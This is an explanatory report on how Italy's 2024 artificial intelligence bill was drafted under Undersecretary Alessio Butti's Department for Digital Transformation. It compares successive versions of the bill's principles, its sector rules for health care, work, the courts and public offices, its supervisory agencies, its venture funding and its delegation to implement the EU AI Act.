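# Alessio Butti and the drafting of Italy's AI bill, approved by the Council of Ministers in April 2024

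## How the Department for Digital Transformation prepared the bill

On 23 April 2024 Italy's cabinet, the Council of Ministers, approved a bill on artificial intelligence proposed by Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and Justice Minister Carlo Nordio. The technical work had begun in the Department for Digital Transformation, an office of the Prime Minister's administration for which the undersecretary Alessio Butti is politically responsible. The bill set out general principles, rules for fields such as health care, work and the courts, and new criminal provisions. It would also let the government write more detailed law later. Parliament amended the text and passed it in September 2025 as Law 132/2025.

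A government bill (*disegno di legge*, or DDL) has no legal force until both chambers of Parliament pass it in the same wording. Before that, officials draft the text, a technical meeting prepares it for the cabinet, and the cabinet votes. The wording can still change between the vote and the submission to Parliament, as it did here. Three versions therefore matter: a working draft of 8 April 2024 (the 8 April draft), the bill the cabinet approved on 23 April (the April bill), and the 26-article version the government submitted to the Senate on 20 May as bill no. 1146 (the Senate text). Article numbers refer to the Senate text unless another version is named.

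### Butti's post and the European law

Butti, a politician from Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party, Fratelli d'Italia, became an undersecretary at the Presidency of the Council of Ministers, the Prime Minister's administration, on 31 October 2022. An undersecretary ranks below a minister and has no vote in the cabinet. On 25 November Meloni delegated to Butti her own powers over technological innovation and digital transformation, expressly including artificial intelligence. The decrees for his appointment and the delegation both appear in the preamble to a *Determinazione direttoriale* of 7 November 2023, an internal act of the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), the government agency that works most closely with the Department.

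The European Union was meanwhile finishing its own law, the AI Act, a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal), with heavier duties and prohibitions for the higher ones. EU negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023, and the European Parliament voted for the text on 13 March 2024. The governments of the member states approved it on 21 May, according to the Senato della Repubblica's dossier on the Italian bill, which had reached the Senate the day before. The Italian drafters were thus working with an EU law that was largely settled but not yet in force.

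The AI Act's duties were due to apply in stages. The government's impact analysis, which the Senato della Repubblica printed in *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024), gives the timetable as it then stood: bans six months after entry into force, rules on general-purpose models and governance after 12 months, most other provisions after 24, and duties for high-risk systems after 36. The government wrote that it had chosen a "zero option", meaning no extra Italian rules, for everything the AI Act already covered. It would legislate only where EU law left room, for instance to name the national authorities or set principles for courts, public offices and hospitals.

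### The expert committee

Preparation began in July 2023, when an interministerial committee on the digital transition decided to revise Italy's strategic programme on AI for 2022–2024. A decree of 13 October 2023 created a coordination committee of experts, in "direct support" of Butti, to update the national strategy.

Butti presented the committee's thirteen members to the press on 9 November 2023. Gianluigi Greco, a computer scientist at the University of Calabria and president of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence, was the chair. The other members included Paolo Benanti, a moral theologian who advises the Pope on AI, and Maria Chiara Carrozza, then head of the National Research Council. AgID's press release, *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023), lists only one professor of law, the constitutional lawyer Edoardo Raffiotta. It describes the committee's task as writing a strategy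 and does not mention a bill.

A technical secretariat at AgID did much of the writing. Butti and the Department had picked fifteen of its nineteen members. The secretariat took the minutes, prepared summaries for Butti and had to draft the committee's final report, which was due to him by 31 January 2024. Its members worked without extra pay and signed confidentiality undertakings, and AgID's rules barred them from sharing confidential papers by ordinary e-mail.

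It is hard to establish how much of the committee's work went into the bill. The full strategy came out only in July 2024, after it was updated to take account of the AI Act, according to a later decree (Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri, 2026). By then the bill had been before the Senate for two months. In an interview for Fortune Italia's *La fabbrica (AI) di San Pietro*, Benanti called the work of such a commission "prepolitical", saying that the experts described the situation and left the decisions to politicians. That description fits a body that supplied analysis and ideas better than one that drafted articles of law.

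### From the March announcement to the Senate

Meloni announced the bill publicly on 12 March 2024, in a video sent to a conference in Rome that the Department and AgID had organised. She said the government was drawing up legislation "based also on" the committee's input (*President Meloni's video message to the event 'L'Intelligenza Artificiale per l'Italia'*, 2024). It would establish principles, add rules to the European ones and support Italian business. The choice of a body to supervise AI was still under study.

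Butti was more specific in his opening speech that day, *Intervento di apertura*. The typescript does not name the speaker, but he refers to "my Department", and AgID's programme lists Butti as giving the introductory report. He promised a bill that would give the Presidency political responsibility for AI, and a national strategy run by the interministerial committee. The supervisor would "foreseeably" be an agency, not an independent authority. He also wanted a foundation and investment funds to bring research to market, and changes to the "golden power", the government's right to block or restrict deals in strategic industries.

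Everything on that list except the golden power appeared in the draft four weeks later. This is probably the best evidence that the Department influenced the bill's overall plan as well as the few passages that mention it.

The government had hoped to finish before Easter, at the end of March, but according to Fortune Italia the ministries needed several more weeks. *Italy considers tougher penalties for AI-related crimes* (Pollina and Amante, 2024), a Reuters report from 9 April, described a 25-article draft that could still change. Two government sources told Reuters to expect cabinet approval by the end of the month.

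The cabinet met on 23 April from 17.47 to 18.56, with several other measures on the agenda. It approved the bill and said it would ask both chambers to schedule it quickly (Consiglio dei ministri, 2024). The government submitted the text to the Senate on 20 May. The impact analysis followed on 24 May, together with a replacement for the technical-legal analysis already printed with the bill.

The only official account of the drafting is one paragraph in the analysis. The Department began the technical inquiry with help from the expert committee. The Presidency later took over and coordinated the work with the other administrations involved. The government does not date the handover, but it must have happened by early April, because the 8 April draft already combines contributions from several offices. The drafters also consulted DG CONNECT, the European Commission's department for digital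 policy, but the analysis does not record when they did so or what the Commission's officials advised. The government states that it held no public consultation.

### What the Department proposed

The 8 April draft is titled *Norme di principio in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024) and time-stamped 14.30. It is visibly unfinished, with notes in brackets showing where some passages came from. Three are labelled "proposta DTD" (proposal of the Department for Digital Transformation): a clause on public procurement, an article creating a foundation, and an article on labelling AI-generated media.

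An unlabelled article may still have come from the Department, which had started the exercise. The draft also seems to draw on an older text. The note on the labelling article reads "art. 8 of the DTD proposal", and the article on the foundation refers to fees under "article 7 below", but article 7 of the 8 April draft deals with how to interpret the law. Most likely, the Department had written its own proposal, with at least eight articles, and someone at the Presidency cut it up and pasted the pieces into the draft.

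Under Article 5(1)(d), the state would steer the electronic platforms that public bodies use to buy goods and services. Buyers of generative AI would be encouraged to favour suppliers that store and process "critical data" in data centres in Italy, and models with high standards of transparency about their training. These preferences had to comply with competition law and the principle of non-discrimination. The text does not ban foreign hosting outright, and it does not define "critical data".

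The Senate text keeps the preference for Italian data centres and extends it to suppliers of AI systems and models in general, whereas the 8 April draft was limited to generative AI. The drafters also added a reference to proportionality, perhaps with EU law in mind. The cabinet communiqué mentions only that the state will guide the procurement platforms and leaves out the location of data.

The Department's most ambitious proposal was a foundation for industrial research, technology transfer and the adoption of AI, set out in Article 19 of the 8 April draft. The Presidency would found it with the economy and university ministries, and would supervise it. Public bodies and companies could join and contribute money. The foundation would choose research programmes to support and would license the resulting datasets, models and software. Journalists, teachers and scientists could use its data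 free of charge, while businesses would pay a fee that went back into the foundation's work. The article exempted the foundation's creation from tax. The draft left the annual cost, in millions of euros, blank.

The foundation was dropped in the following two weeks. In another version of *Norme di principio in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, undated but clearly later, the chapter heading still refers to a "foundation for artificial intelligence", but article 19 now provides for a trial of AI in the foreign ministry's services. This version also exempts the police, as well as the armed forces, from the law when they act for defence and national security. The police exemption helps date it, because the same exemption is in the communiqué of 23 April but not in the 8 April draft or the Senate text. The foundation had therefore been removed before the cabinet met, and the communiqué does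 not mention it. In the Senate text, article 19 gives the foreign ministry's project €300,000 a year for 2025 and 2026.

The available sources don't explain why the foundation was removed, but money is a reasonable guess. Nobody had filled in the cost, and the government later presented the bill as having almost no effect on public spending, which would have been difficult with a new state foundation to fund every year. The removal was a little careless, because a month after the cabinet vote the impact analysis still referred to "foundations" that would support digital platforms for datasets and models.

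Article 23 amends Italy's code on audiovisual media to require labels on informational content from television, radio and streaming providers that AI has generated or altered in a way that presents "data, facts and information" as real when they are not. The label is a visible mark with the letters "IA" (*intelligenza artificiale*) or, for sound, an audio announcement. It must appear at the beginning and end of both the programme and the item, and after every advertising break. Video-sharing platforms must give users a way to declare that their uploads contain AI-generated material.

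The marking rule became milder before the bill reached the Senate. Under the 8 April draft, openly creative or satirical works needed the mark only at the start and the end, but the bill approved that month exempted them completely. In both the draft and the communiqué, the communications regulator AGCOM was to issue a binding regulation. Under the Senate text, AGCOM is instead to promote codes of conduct with broadcasters and platforms, so this change came after the cabinet had voted.

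Others besides the Department had proposed making AI-generated content recognisable. According to the government's technical-legal analysis, fourteen AI bills from majority and opposition parties were already before Parliament, and at least four of them addressed this. A separate commission on AI and publishing, chaired by Benanti, had also recommended watermarks.

The Department's two surviving proposals later caused difficulties with the European Commission. EU rules require member states to notify the Commission of draft technical regulations, and the Italian government notified it of this bill. Burelli reports in a legal commentary that the Commission's opinion concerned articles 5(1)(d) and 23. The drafters had consulted DG CONNECT officials in the spring, but this had not settled the matter. A committee opinion from the Camera dei deputati shows that the preference for domestic data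 centres was still under discussion when the bill reached the lower house.

### Health, justice and publishing

Other offices also contributed to the 8 April draft. The health ministry's proposed article on AI in electronic health records, which included a national platform to assist doctors, remained in the bill as article 9. The justice ministry was late with its text on courts, and the table of contents marks that article "awaiting text", although the body of the draft already contained a provisional version. That version let courts use AI to prepare draft rulings, but this permission was removed before the cabinet vote.

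The copyright article took more negotiation. The 8 April draft credits it to the Department for Information and Publishing, which is also part of the Presidency but answers to another undersecretary, Alberto Barachini of Forza Italia. Barachini initiated Benanti's publishing commission. Benanti also sat on Butti's expert committee, so the two offices shared at least one adviser.

The dispute concerned the use of protected works to train AI models. Italian copyright law already contained two exceptions for automated copying of text and data. Article 70-ter lets research organisations copy for scientific purposes. Article 70-quater lets anyone with lawful access make copies unless the rights holder has opted out by reserving the use. The 8 April draft applied both exceptions to AI and added new duties. Developers relying on the opt-out exception would have to take measures to identify the works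 they were free to use and to enable the source and author to be named, unless naming them was impossible. Any contract to the contrary would be void.

By 12 April the two departments were close to a compromise, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, here's what's in the government's bill in the Cdm today*. The new wording allowed protected works in training data in accordance with the two existing exceptions. Technical experts who had worked on it told the newspaper that it reduced the risk of a clash with the Commission's powers under the EU copyright directive. The Senate text does the same in one sentence, with no duty to identify or credit anything. Judged by the text alone, the publishing department gave up more, since the dropped duties were in the article that carried its name. But no source reports each side's position in the talks.

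On 23 April the Council of Ministers still announced that the bill would ensure the identification of works whose owners had not reserved their use, which is the wording of the 8 April draft. Either the Council approved a version that still contained this duty, or the press office was working from older documents.

### The Enterprise Minister

Adolfo Urso, Minister for Enterprises and Made in Italy, had an interest in the bill. The Dipartimento per la trasformazione digitale notes in *Strategia Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026* (2024) that the economic development ministry, the predecessor of Urso's, had published proposals for a national AI strategy in 2020. Under Meloni, Butti was responsible for that work.

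There is little direct evidence of friction between Butti and Urso. Razzante (2024), in *La guerra nel centrodestra per il controllo dei media*, wrote that they were competing for powers over the digital sector "not without friction", but this is an opinion column published seven months after the cabinet meeting, and it mentions no quarrel over the drafting. Urso's ministry is also missing from the list of administrations in the impact analysis, which names defence, justice, economy, universities, health and the publishing department. This proves little, because the labour and foreign ministries are missing too, though the bill gives each of them a task, and the health ministry is listed twice, possibly once in place of another.

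Changes to the text show that Urso's ministry gained influence at the Department's expense in the last weeks of drafting. Under the 8 April draft, the Department and the National Cybersecurity Agency were to put public money into venture capital funds, and Urso's ministry had no role. The Senate text routes a much larger sum through the ministry's own venture capital fund. It also requires the Presidency to consult the Enterprise Minister on industrial policy when writing the national strategy, which the 8 April draft did not. The shift may reflect a dispute, or only the need to find the billion euros that Meloni had promised in March.

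### Why Meloni and Nordio were the proposers

Butti's name is not on the front page of the bill because, under the constitution, bills go to the cabinet from the Prime Minister or ministers, and he was neither. He exercised Meloni's powers, so the Department's text had to go forward in her name. Nordio had a part because the bill amends the criminal code, regulates AI in the courts and authorises the government to revise criminal law further, through decrees that the Prime Minister and the Justice Minister must propose together. Blitz Quotidiano reported in *Video e immagini alterati con l'intelligenza artificiale* that Nordio also presented the criminal provisions to the press, while Urso spoke about business.

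On 27 June 2024 the software trade association AssoSoftware published its first comments on the bill, *DdL Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024), with "DDL Butti" in brackets on the cover. The association gave no reason for the label. The name fits the bill's origins in the Department better than its final form, to which the health, justice and publishing offices had all contributed.

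## The principles and the rules for each sector

Articles 1 to 6 of the bill apply to AI in general and mostly state aims. Articles 7 to 15 set more concrete rules for particular fields. Under most of these rules, a doctor, official, professional or judge may use AI for help but must make the decision personally.

### What "anthropocentric" means

Article 1 promotes a "correct, transparent and responsible" use of AI "in an anthropocentric dimension". The definitions in article 2 don't cover "anthropocentric", but the government explained the word in the impact analysis printed by the Senato della Repubblica. According to the analysis, human self-determination should be at the centre of all development and use of AI. People should make informed choices about which decisions to delegate to a system, and they should supervise it at every stage. Burelli reads article 1 in the same way.

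The word therefore concerns who decides and does not imply that Italy should use less AI. The impact analysis treats low uptake as a weakness, noting that only 5% of Italian firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2023, below the European average.

The 2024 text was weaker than this explanation, because Article 3 required respect for human autonomy and decision-making power but did not mention human supervision. Senators added human oversight and intervention to the article in the version they passed on 20 March 2025 (Senato della Repubblica, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025).

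### The general principles

Article 3 requires people who research, develop or use AI to respect constitutional rights, EU law and a list of principles, including transparency, proportionality, accuracy, non-discrimination, equality of the sexes and sustainability. The 8 April draft, *Norme di principio in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, also listed ethics, robustness and the economic value of data. The Council of Ministers' summary of 23 April left out ethics, and the Senate text left out all three. The list was probably easy to change because little depends on it.

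The rest of article 3 is more specific about what AI should be like:

- People must be able to know how a system works and to get an explanation of it.
- Its use must not harm the democratic conduct of political and institutional life.
- Cybersecurity is an "essential precondition" throughout a system's life. It includes controls against attempts to change the system's behaviour, performance or security settings.
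- Disabled people have full access to AI systems on an equal basis.

Most of this seems hard to enforce. Article 3 requires, for example, that someone guarantee and supervise the quality of the data used to develop AI, but it does not specify who. The data protection authority noted in its opinion on the bill, *Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge recante disposizioni e deleghe* (Garante Privacy, 2024), that this duty has no specific penalty. A judge could use the principles to interpret other rules, but a citizen who thought that large numbers of AI-generated messages had damaged an election would struggle to base a claim on article 3 alone. The clause on disabled people comes closest to creating a right, because it "guarantees" access, but it does not specify whether the developer, the employer or the public office must provide it.

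Article 4 has more force, partly because existing data protection law supports it. Organisations must explain in clear and simple language how they process personal data when people use AI, so that users can object to improper processing. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to access AI technologies. Those aged 14 to 17 can consent to the processing of their own data, provided the information about it is easy to find and understand. The article also protects media freedom and pluralism, but only as a principle.

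Article 5 covers economic policy. It requires public authorities to promote AI in industry, encourage a competitive market and make good data easier to obtain, though a company could not sue the state for doing too little to promote productivity. The article also contains the Department's procurement clause.

Article 6 exempts the intelligence services from the law when they act for national security, the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) when it protects national security in cyberspace, and the armed forces when they act for national defence. In the 8 April draft the words on defence were still in square brackets, so the drafters had not yet settled that point. The exempt bodies must still respect constitutional rights and democratic life, and the requirement of good data still applies. The Prime Minister would set the details in regulations, after hearing the parliamentary committee that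 oversees the intelligence services. Those regulations would also cover private contractors working only for national security.

### Objections to the general articles

One complaint was that the bill was vague. On 20 November 2024, with Butti in the room, the opposition senator Lorenzo Basso presented an amendment to specify its aims more clearly, according to the committee record published by Senato della Repubblica (2024). In June, parliament's own researchers had noted in Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024) that the bill defines an "AI system" exactly as the AI Act does, but defines "AI models" differently. The AI Act defines only "general-purpose" models, and in more detail. The researchers warned that the mismatch could make Italian and European law harder to reconcile.

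The government had written in its technical-legal analysis that all three definitions in article 2 were consistent with EU law, but it claimed an exact match only for "AI system". This does not answer the point about models.

The Garante Privacy supported the bill's purpose but thought its many programmatic clauses might overlap with the AI Act. On data protection, it proposed replacing two paragraphs of article 4 with one general article referring to the existing law. The government had already answered the concern about overlap in May with its "zero option" on everything the AI Act covered. It also pointed to article 1(2), which requires courts and officials to interpret the whole law in conformity with EU law.

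That clause improved on the 8 April draft, in which article 7 required the law to be interpreted by its own principles and did not mention Europe. The reference to EU law appears in a later version, *Schema di disegno di legge recante disposizioni e delega al Governo*. It helps where Italian and EU law conflict but does not prevent repetition, and article 4 repeats rules that already bind anyone who handles personal data. The authority later softened its tone, and its president told a parliamentary committee that the finished law sets out important principles within the margins the AI Act allows (Stanzione (2026), in *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*).

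The scope of the rule on minors is a different problem. For teenagers of 14 and over, article 4 covers consent to the processing of personal data, but for younger children it covers "access" to AI technologies in general. Read literally, it would require a 13-year-old to get a parent's permission to use a translation tool or a video game with AI in it, even one that collects no data. The parliamentary researchers thought the rule followed the existing one in the privacy code, which lets children consent to online services from the age of 14. But the privacy code's rule is about data, and article 4 is worded more broadly.

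The Garante Privacy also pointed out that the article contained no age checks, so children could easily get round it, and that it fixed the age at 14 although Parliament was considering bills to change the threshold in the privacy code. The authority suggested referring to the code instead, so that the two ages would always match. The government's analyses of May 2024 do not cover the rule on minors. The final law, Parlamento italiano's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), still sets the age at 14.

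### Health care and medical research

Article 7 allows AI to support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy. The decision always rests with "the medical profession". The 8 April draft had left it to "the health professional", a broader term that would more naturally include nurses and physiotherapists. Health services may not use AI to select patients or restrict their access to care on discriminatory grounds. The article requires systems to be reliable and to be checked and updated periodically, but does not specify who must do this or how often.

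The bill gives patients the right to know that AI is in use and to be informed about the logic behind its decisions, which is one of its clearer individual rights. Oddly, the right also covers information about the technology's "advantages" for diagnosis and treatment but not its risks.

Article 8 is mainly for researchers. It declares that public bodies and private non-profits serve a significant public interest when they process data to build AI for health care. This declaration can provide a legal basis under EU data protection law for using sensitive data, such as medical records. The researchers may also reuse data collected for another purpose without asking for consent again, as long as they have removed direct identifiers such as names. The 8 April draft did not require them to remove any identifiers.

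The government's explanatory report, quoted by the Senato della Repubblica, gives the example of patients who have agreed to the use of their data in the search for a cure for one disease. Researchers should be able to use the same data in other research. They need an ethics committee's approval and must notify the data protection authority. They can begin if the authority does not block the project within thirty days. A general notice on a website is enough to inform the patients.

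The Garante Privacy objected to several parts of this. It found the legal basis too imprecise, wanted the safeguards that EU law requires for research, and asked to delete the website notice, which it considered incompatible with this kind of reuse. It also asked for a statement that its powers would continue after the thirty days. This last point was largely a matter of drafting, because the Senate text already preserves its powers of inspection and sanction in a separate paragraph. The other objections were more serious. The government argued in the explanatory report that medical research in the public interest should not need fresh consent each time its scope changes. That is a reason to allow reuse, but not to tell patients about it only through a website.

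Under article 9, the national agency for regional health services, AGENAS, would run an AI platform for local care. The platform would help health workers take charge of patients, give doctors non-binding suggestions and help the public use community health centres. The health minister would regulate other uses of AI in this area by decree. The article provides no new money, although Italy's EU-funded recovery plan had already set aside €50 million for a pilot project on AI in primary care.

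The bill makes AGENAS responsible for the data on the platform and lets it decide which types to process. The Garante Privacy thought that the ministry should be responsible instead, and that a regulation, or at least a ministerial decree, should set the data rules. In May 2025, it reminded the Chamber of Deputies of its earlier remarks on the bill and noted that legislators had not adopted all of them (Garante Privacy, 2025).

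### Work and the professions

Article 10 lets employers use AI to improve working conditions, protect workers' health and raise productivity. Their use of AI must be safe, reliable and transparent, and must respect workers' dignity and privacy. Unlike the articles on doctors, officials and judges, article 10 does not reserve any decision for a human. A worker who objected to a dismissal decided by software would have to rely on the general principle in article 3 or on other laws.

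The employer's duty to inform workers is enforceable because article 10 refers to a 1997 decree, which already requires employers to disclose the use of fully automated systems for hiring, managing, monitoring or dismissing people. The Garante Privacy pointed out that this leaves out partly automated systems and asked that the duty not be limited to what the decree covers. It also wanted article 10 to apply expressly to recruitment, where employers often use AI to screen candidates.

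The bill's protection of workers against discrimination became less direct during drafting. The 8 April draft banned any use of AI that had the effect of discriminating against a worker. In the Senate text, AI used to manage employment "guarantees" workers' inviolable rights without discrimination. A ban on a discriminatory effect is easier to use in court because the worker knows what to prove. Other anti-discrimination law still applies, so workers may lose little protection in practice.

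The AI Act treats systems for recruiting and managing workers as high-risk, but it also expressly allows member states to adopt rules more favourable to workers, as the Italian Senate noted. The government mostly chose not to do so, and its general defence, that it had avoided duplicating the AI Act, is not very persuasive here.

Article 11 creates an observatory at the labour ministry, chaired by the minister or a representative. It would write a strategy for AI at work, monitor the effect on jobs, identify the sectors most affected and promote training, but it would have no power over employers. Its members would be unpaid, and the ministry would have to run it with existing resources.

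Article 12 applies to lawyers, accountants, architects and others who sell intellectual services. They may use AI "exclusively" for tasks that support their work, and their own intellectual work must prevail. They must also tell clients, in clear, simple and complete language, which AI systems they use.

According to the explanatory report, human critical thinking must always prevail over the AI tool. The parliamentary researchers inferred that the limit on AI use is qualitative rather than quantitative. A lawyer could perhaps let AI write most of a contract's text, as long as the legal judgement was the lawyer's own. This reading is sensible, but a client would struggle to prove a breach. The duty to inform is much easier to check, though the article sets no penalty for breaching either requirement.

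### Public administration

Under article 13, public offices may use AI to work faster and improve their services. People affected must be able to find out how the system works and trace its use. AI may only support the official who makes the decision, who remains solely responsible for it. Offices must also train their staff, again without extra money.

The administrative courts had already developed similar rules. In April 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled in favour of secondary school teachers who had challenged their assignments by an algorithm. It had sent them to types of school where they had never worked and to provinces far from home, while lower-ranked colleagues later got the posts they wanted, and nobody could explain why. The court held that the public must be able to know how such an algorithm works and that judges must be able to review it. In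 December 2019 it added that a human being must be able to check, confirm or overturn an automated decision.

Article 13 thus puts into legislation much of what citizens could already argue in court, and they could challenge a decision that ignored the article. It may be stricter than the April judgment in one respect, because it makes no exception for simple, repetitive tasks, such as sorting applications by fixed rules, if the software counts as AI. The court had welcomed full automation of such tasks.

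### The courts

The rule for judges changed more than any other sector rule during April. The table compares three versions.

| | 8 April draft (article 15) | Cabinet summary, 23 April | Senate text (article 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organising and simplifying judicial work | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Searching case law and legal writing | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Research to identify lines of interpretation | Allowed | Allowed | Not mentioned |
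| Preparing draft rulings | Allowed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Other uses | "Every other" supporting use | Not listed | Not listed |
| Is the list exclusive? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who decides on law, facts, evidence and the ruling? | The judge | The judge | The judge |

*Norme di principio in materia di intelligenza artificiale* would have allowed a judge hearing a claim for unpaid rent, for example, to give the case file to an AI system and ask for draft rulings (*bozze di provvedimenti*), complete with reasons. The judge would then have had to assess the law and the evidence, correct the draft and adopt it.

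The Council of Ministers allowed AI in the courts "exclusively" for supporting purposes, which it listed as organising work and legal research. A judge could still ask for similar cases and for how courts usually interpret the disputed clause, but could not ask for a draft. The argument that a draft is also a form of support is weak, given the word "exclusively" and the removal of drafts from the list.

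Under the Senate text, judges can still use an AI system to search for precedents. It is less clear whether the system may also report which interpretation prevails, because the drafters removed the reference to this, although a good search would show it anyway. A summary of the parties' arguments is harder to classify, since it could count as simplifying the judge's work or as a first step in evaluating the facts.

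In all three versions, the judge makes the final decision. The drafters removed the judge's option of starting from a finished text. They gave no public reason, but a judge with hundreds of pending cases might sign a plausible draft without much thought.

The parliamentary researchers concluded that article 14 would not allow "predictive justice", meaning systems that use past rulings to forecast the outcome of a case. In its opinion on the bill, the Senate's justice committee warned that predictive justice could affect the transparency of decisions and professional and disciplinary liability (Senato della Repubblica). The AI Act classifies AI for the administration of justice as high-risk but does not forbid it. The Italian rule is therefore stricter, and this difference became part of the wider dispute over compatibility with EU law.

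Article 14 does not make a ruling void if a judge has used AI to write it. A losing party would probably have to appeal on an ordinary ground, such as defective reasoning. The justice ministry would regulate the use of AI in the ordinary courts, while the administrative courts and the Court of Auditors would follow their own rules.

Article 15 gives the *tribunale*, the ordinary court of first instance, exclusive jurisdiction over civil cases about how an AI system works. Justices of the peace, who handle smaller claims, could no longer hear these cases, however little money was at stake. The article needs no further rules to take effect.

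## Who would run AI policy, and what was delegated to the government

Articles 17 to 22 of the bill set out who would plan, promote and police AI. Nearly all of these tasks would stay within the government, and Butti's Department would have a part in most of them.

### The national strategy

Under article 17, the Department writes and updates the national AI strategy, and the interministerial committee on the digital transition approves it at least every two years. The Prime Minister chairs this committee, and its regular members are the ministers for public administration, the economy, justice and health. The bill adds the university minister, and other ministers attend when a matter concerns them, according to the research dossier of the Senato della Repubblica.

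The strategy should encourage public bodies and companies to work together, promote research and steer business incentives. The Department coordinates and monitors the work, with help from AgID and with ACN's agreement on matters within its remit. Parliament receives the results every year but has no vote on the strategy.

The government's impact analysis, printed by the Senato della Repubblica, is inconsistent about who prepares the strategy. One passage gives the task to the interministerial committee, and another gives it to the Department. The 8 April draft, *Norme di principio in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, clearly assigns preparation to the Department and approval to the committee. This is a real power for an office whose political head has no vote in the cabinet, because ministers would be voting on a text the Department had written. The Department would also report on the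 progress of its own plan, which is not ideal.

### What the two agencies would do

Article 18 makes AgID and ACN the "national authorities for artificial intelligence". AgID promotes the development of AI and handles notification, which means approving and monitoring the bodies that check whether AI systems meet the legal requirements. ACN supervises the AI systems and can inspect and impose penalties. If a company sold a faulty face recognition system, for example, ACN would investigate the company, and AgID would deal with any outside body that had wrongly certified the system.

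The agencies would also jointly run spaces where developers can test new systems. They would consult the defence ministry about systems with both civilian and military uses, a requirement that was not in the 8 April draft.

Both agencies would have to promote AI as well as control it. AgID would encourage the industry and vet the bodies that check its products. The Council of Ministers announced in April 2024 that ACN would develop AI for cybersecurity, including through partnerships with private companies. ACN would also supervise AI systems in general.

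A coordinating committee at the Presidency would bring together the directors general of the two agencies and the head of the Department. Butti's office would hold one of the three seats, although it could not inspect or fine anyone itself. The parliamentary researchers suggested that the bill at least outline how the committee would work and cooperate with other authorities.

The government promised that both agencies would manage with their existing staff and money. The Senate's budget office asked for figures to support this. It noted that AgID had ended 2023 with a surplus of €29.5 million, so there may have been some room in its budget. The surplus does not show, however, that AgID had enough AI specialists.

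### The dispute over independence

The impact analysis twice calls AgID and ACN "independent authorities". But Article 18 requires them to cooperate with "other" public administrations and with the independent authorities, which puts the two agencies in the first group. Butti had drawn the same distinction in March. The label is therefore wrong in the usual Italian sense of a body outside the government's control, such as the data protection authority. The AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers independently and impartially, and the government may have meant only that.

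The opposition Democratic Party wanted a single independent authority. In a June 2025 dossier, *DDL sull’intelligenza artificiale*, the party's deputies (Deputati PD) argued that a government agency should not manage AI, whoever the Prime Minister was. They also feared that dividing the powers among several bodies would cause confusion.

These objections are separate, and a single government agency would resolve only the second. The objection about control seems stronger to anyone who expects the state to be a major user of AI. Article 13 encourages public offices to use it, so ACN might have to investigate a ministry of the government it answers to. ACN could still investigate well, but citizens would have less reason to trust its findings.

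According to the impact analysis, the government chose the two agencies to use the expertise that existing bodies already had, especially in specialised fields such as cybersecurity. Using existing agencies also avoids the cost of setting up a new authority. The argument is reasonable on competence, but it does not address government control.

Article 18(3) preserves all the data protection authority's existing powers, a safeguard missing from the 8 April draft. But the bill gives the authority no new supervisory role under the AI Act and no seat on the coordinating committee. The authority could act if an AI system misused personal data, but ACN would handle systems that were dangerous for other reasons.

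### Where the billion euros came from

Article 21 provides for public investment in companies working on AI, cybersecurity, quantum computing and telecommunications. CDP Venture Capital, a state-backed fund manager, would manage the investments in both versions of the article, but the money and the investors changed.

| | 8 April draft | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum amount | €148.5 million | €1 billion |
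| Public investor | The Department and ACN, in equal shares | The Enterprise Ministry |
| Source of the money | Earlier digital and cybersecurity spending | The existing venture capital support fund |
| The Department's role | Investor, with representatives on the funds' governing bodies | Representatives only |

The 8 April draft set aside €89.1 million for AI, quantum computing and cybersecurity, and €59.4 million for telecommunications. Of the total, €75 million came from spending that a 2021 decree-law had authorised, and €73.5 million came from the fund for Italy's national cybersecurity strategy.

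The €1 billion in the Senate text also came from existing funds. According to the Senate, the government explained that the resources of the venture capital support fund had already gone to CDP Venture Capital, and that the relevant treasury account held about €1.77 billion. Article 21 authorises the use of up to €1 billion of this for the chosen sectors, but does not oblige anyone to invest the full amount.

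The 8 April draft would have moved €148.5 million into venture capital from other budgets. The Senate text gave a larger figure but mainly reserved money that was already there, so the draft might have added more. The larger figure could still matter to AI companies, because without article 21 the fund could have spent the same money on other industries. To qualify, companies must have their registered and operating offices in Italy. Most of the conditions favour small and medium-sized firms, but larger ones can also receive money if they might become "national technology champions".

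By June 2026, CDP Venture Capital had allocated just over €300 million to AI, according to *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 177 del 10 giugno* (2026), a summary by ANCE, the Italian builders' association. The money had supported more than 150 start-ups and about 20 funds run by other managers. The summary also mentions more than €500 million of new investment over the following three years. It doesn't show how much of this CDP Venture Capital would have invested without the law.

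The Democratic Party's deputies complained that the bill provided no extra money for modernising public offices. Article 26 does rule out new public spending, except for the foreign ministry's small AI project. The Senate budget office said that such a clause does not by itself guarantee that a law will cost nothing.

### The delegation on the AI Act

Article 22 contains two delegations, in which Parliament lets the government write detailed law within stated limits and by a deadline. The resulting legislative decrees have the force of law without another parliamentary vote, although committees can examine the drafts and give an opinion.

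The first delegation gives the government twelve months from the new law's entry into force to adapt Italian law to the AI Act. The Prime Minister or the Minister for European Affairs proposes the decrees together with the minister mainly responsible for the subject, and the other ministers concerned must agree. The parliamentary committees then give their opinions. If their deadline falls in the last thirty days of the government's twelve months, the government gets three more months. If the government rejects the budget committees' conditions on how to pay for a decree, it must send the draft back to them.

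The government must designate a market surveillance authority, a notifying authority and a contact point for the EU institutions. The most important limit on this delegation is that the designations must comply with article 18, so the government could not use it to replace AgID and ACN with the single independent authority that the Democratic Party wanted.

Most of the other criteria concern education:

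- The government should provide AI literacy courses and strengthen science, technology and arts teaching in schools.
- Universities and higher technical institutes should teach students to understand AI systems and interpret their output, including the legal aspects.
- Professional bodies should train their members, whose fees may reflect the responsibilities and risks of using AI.
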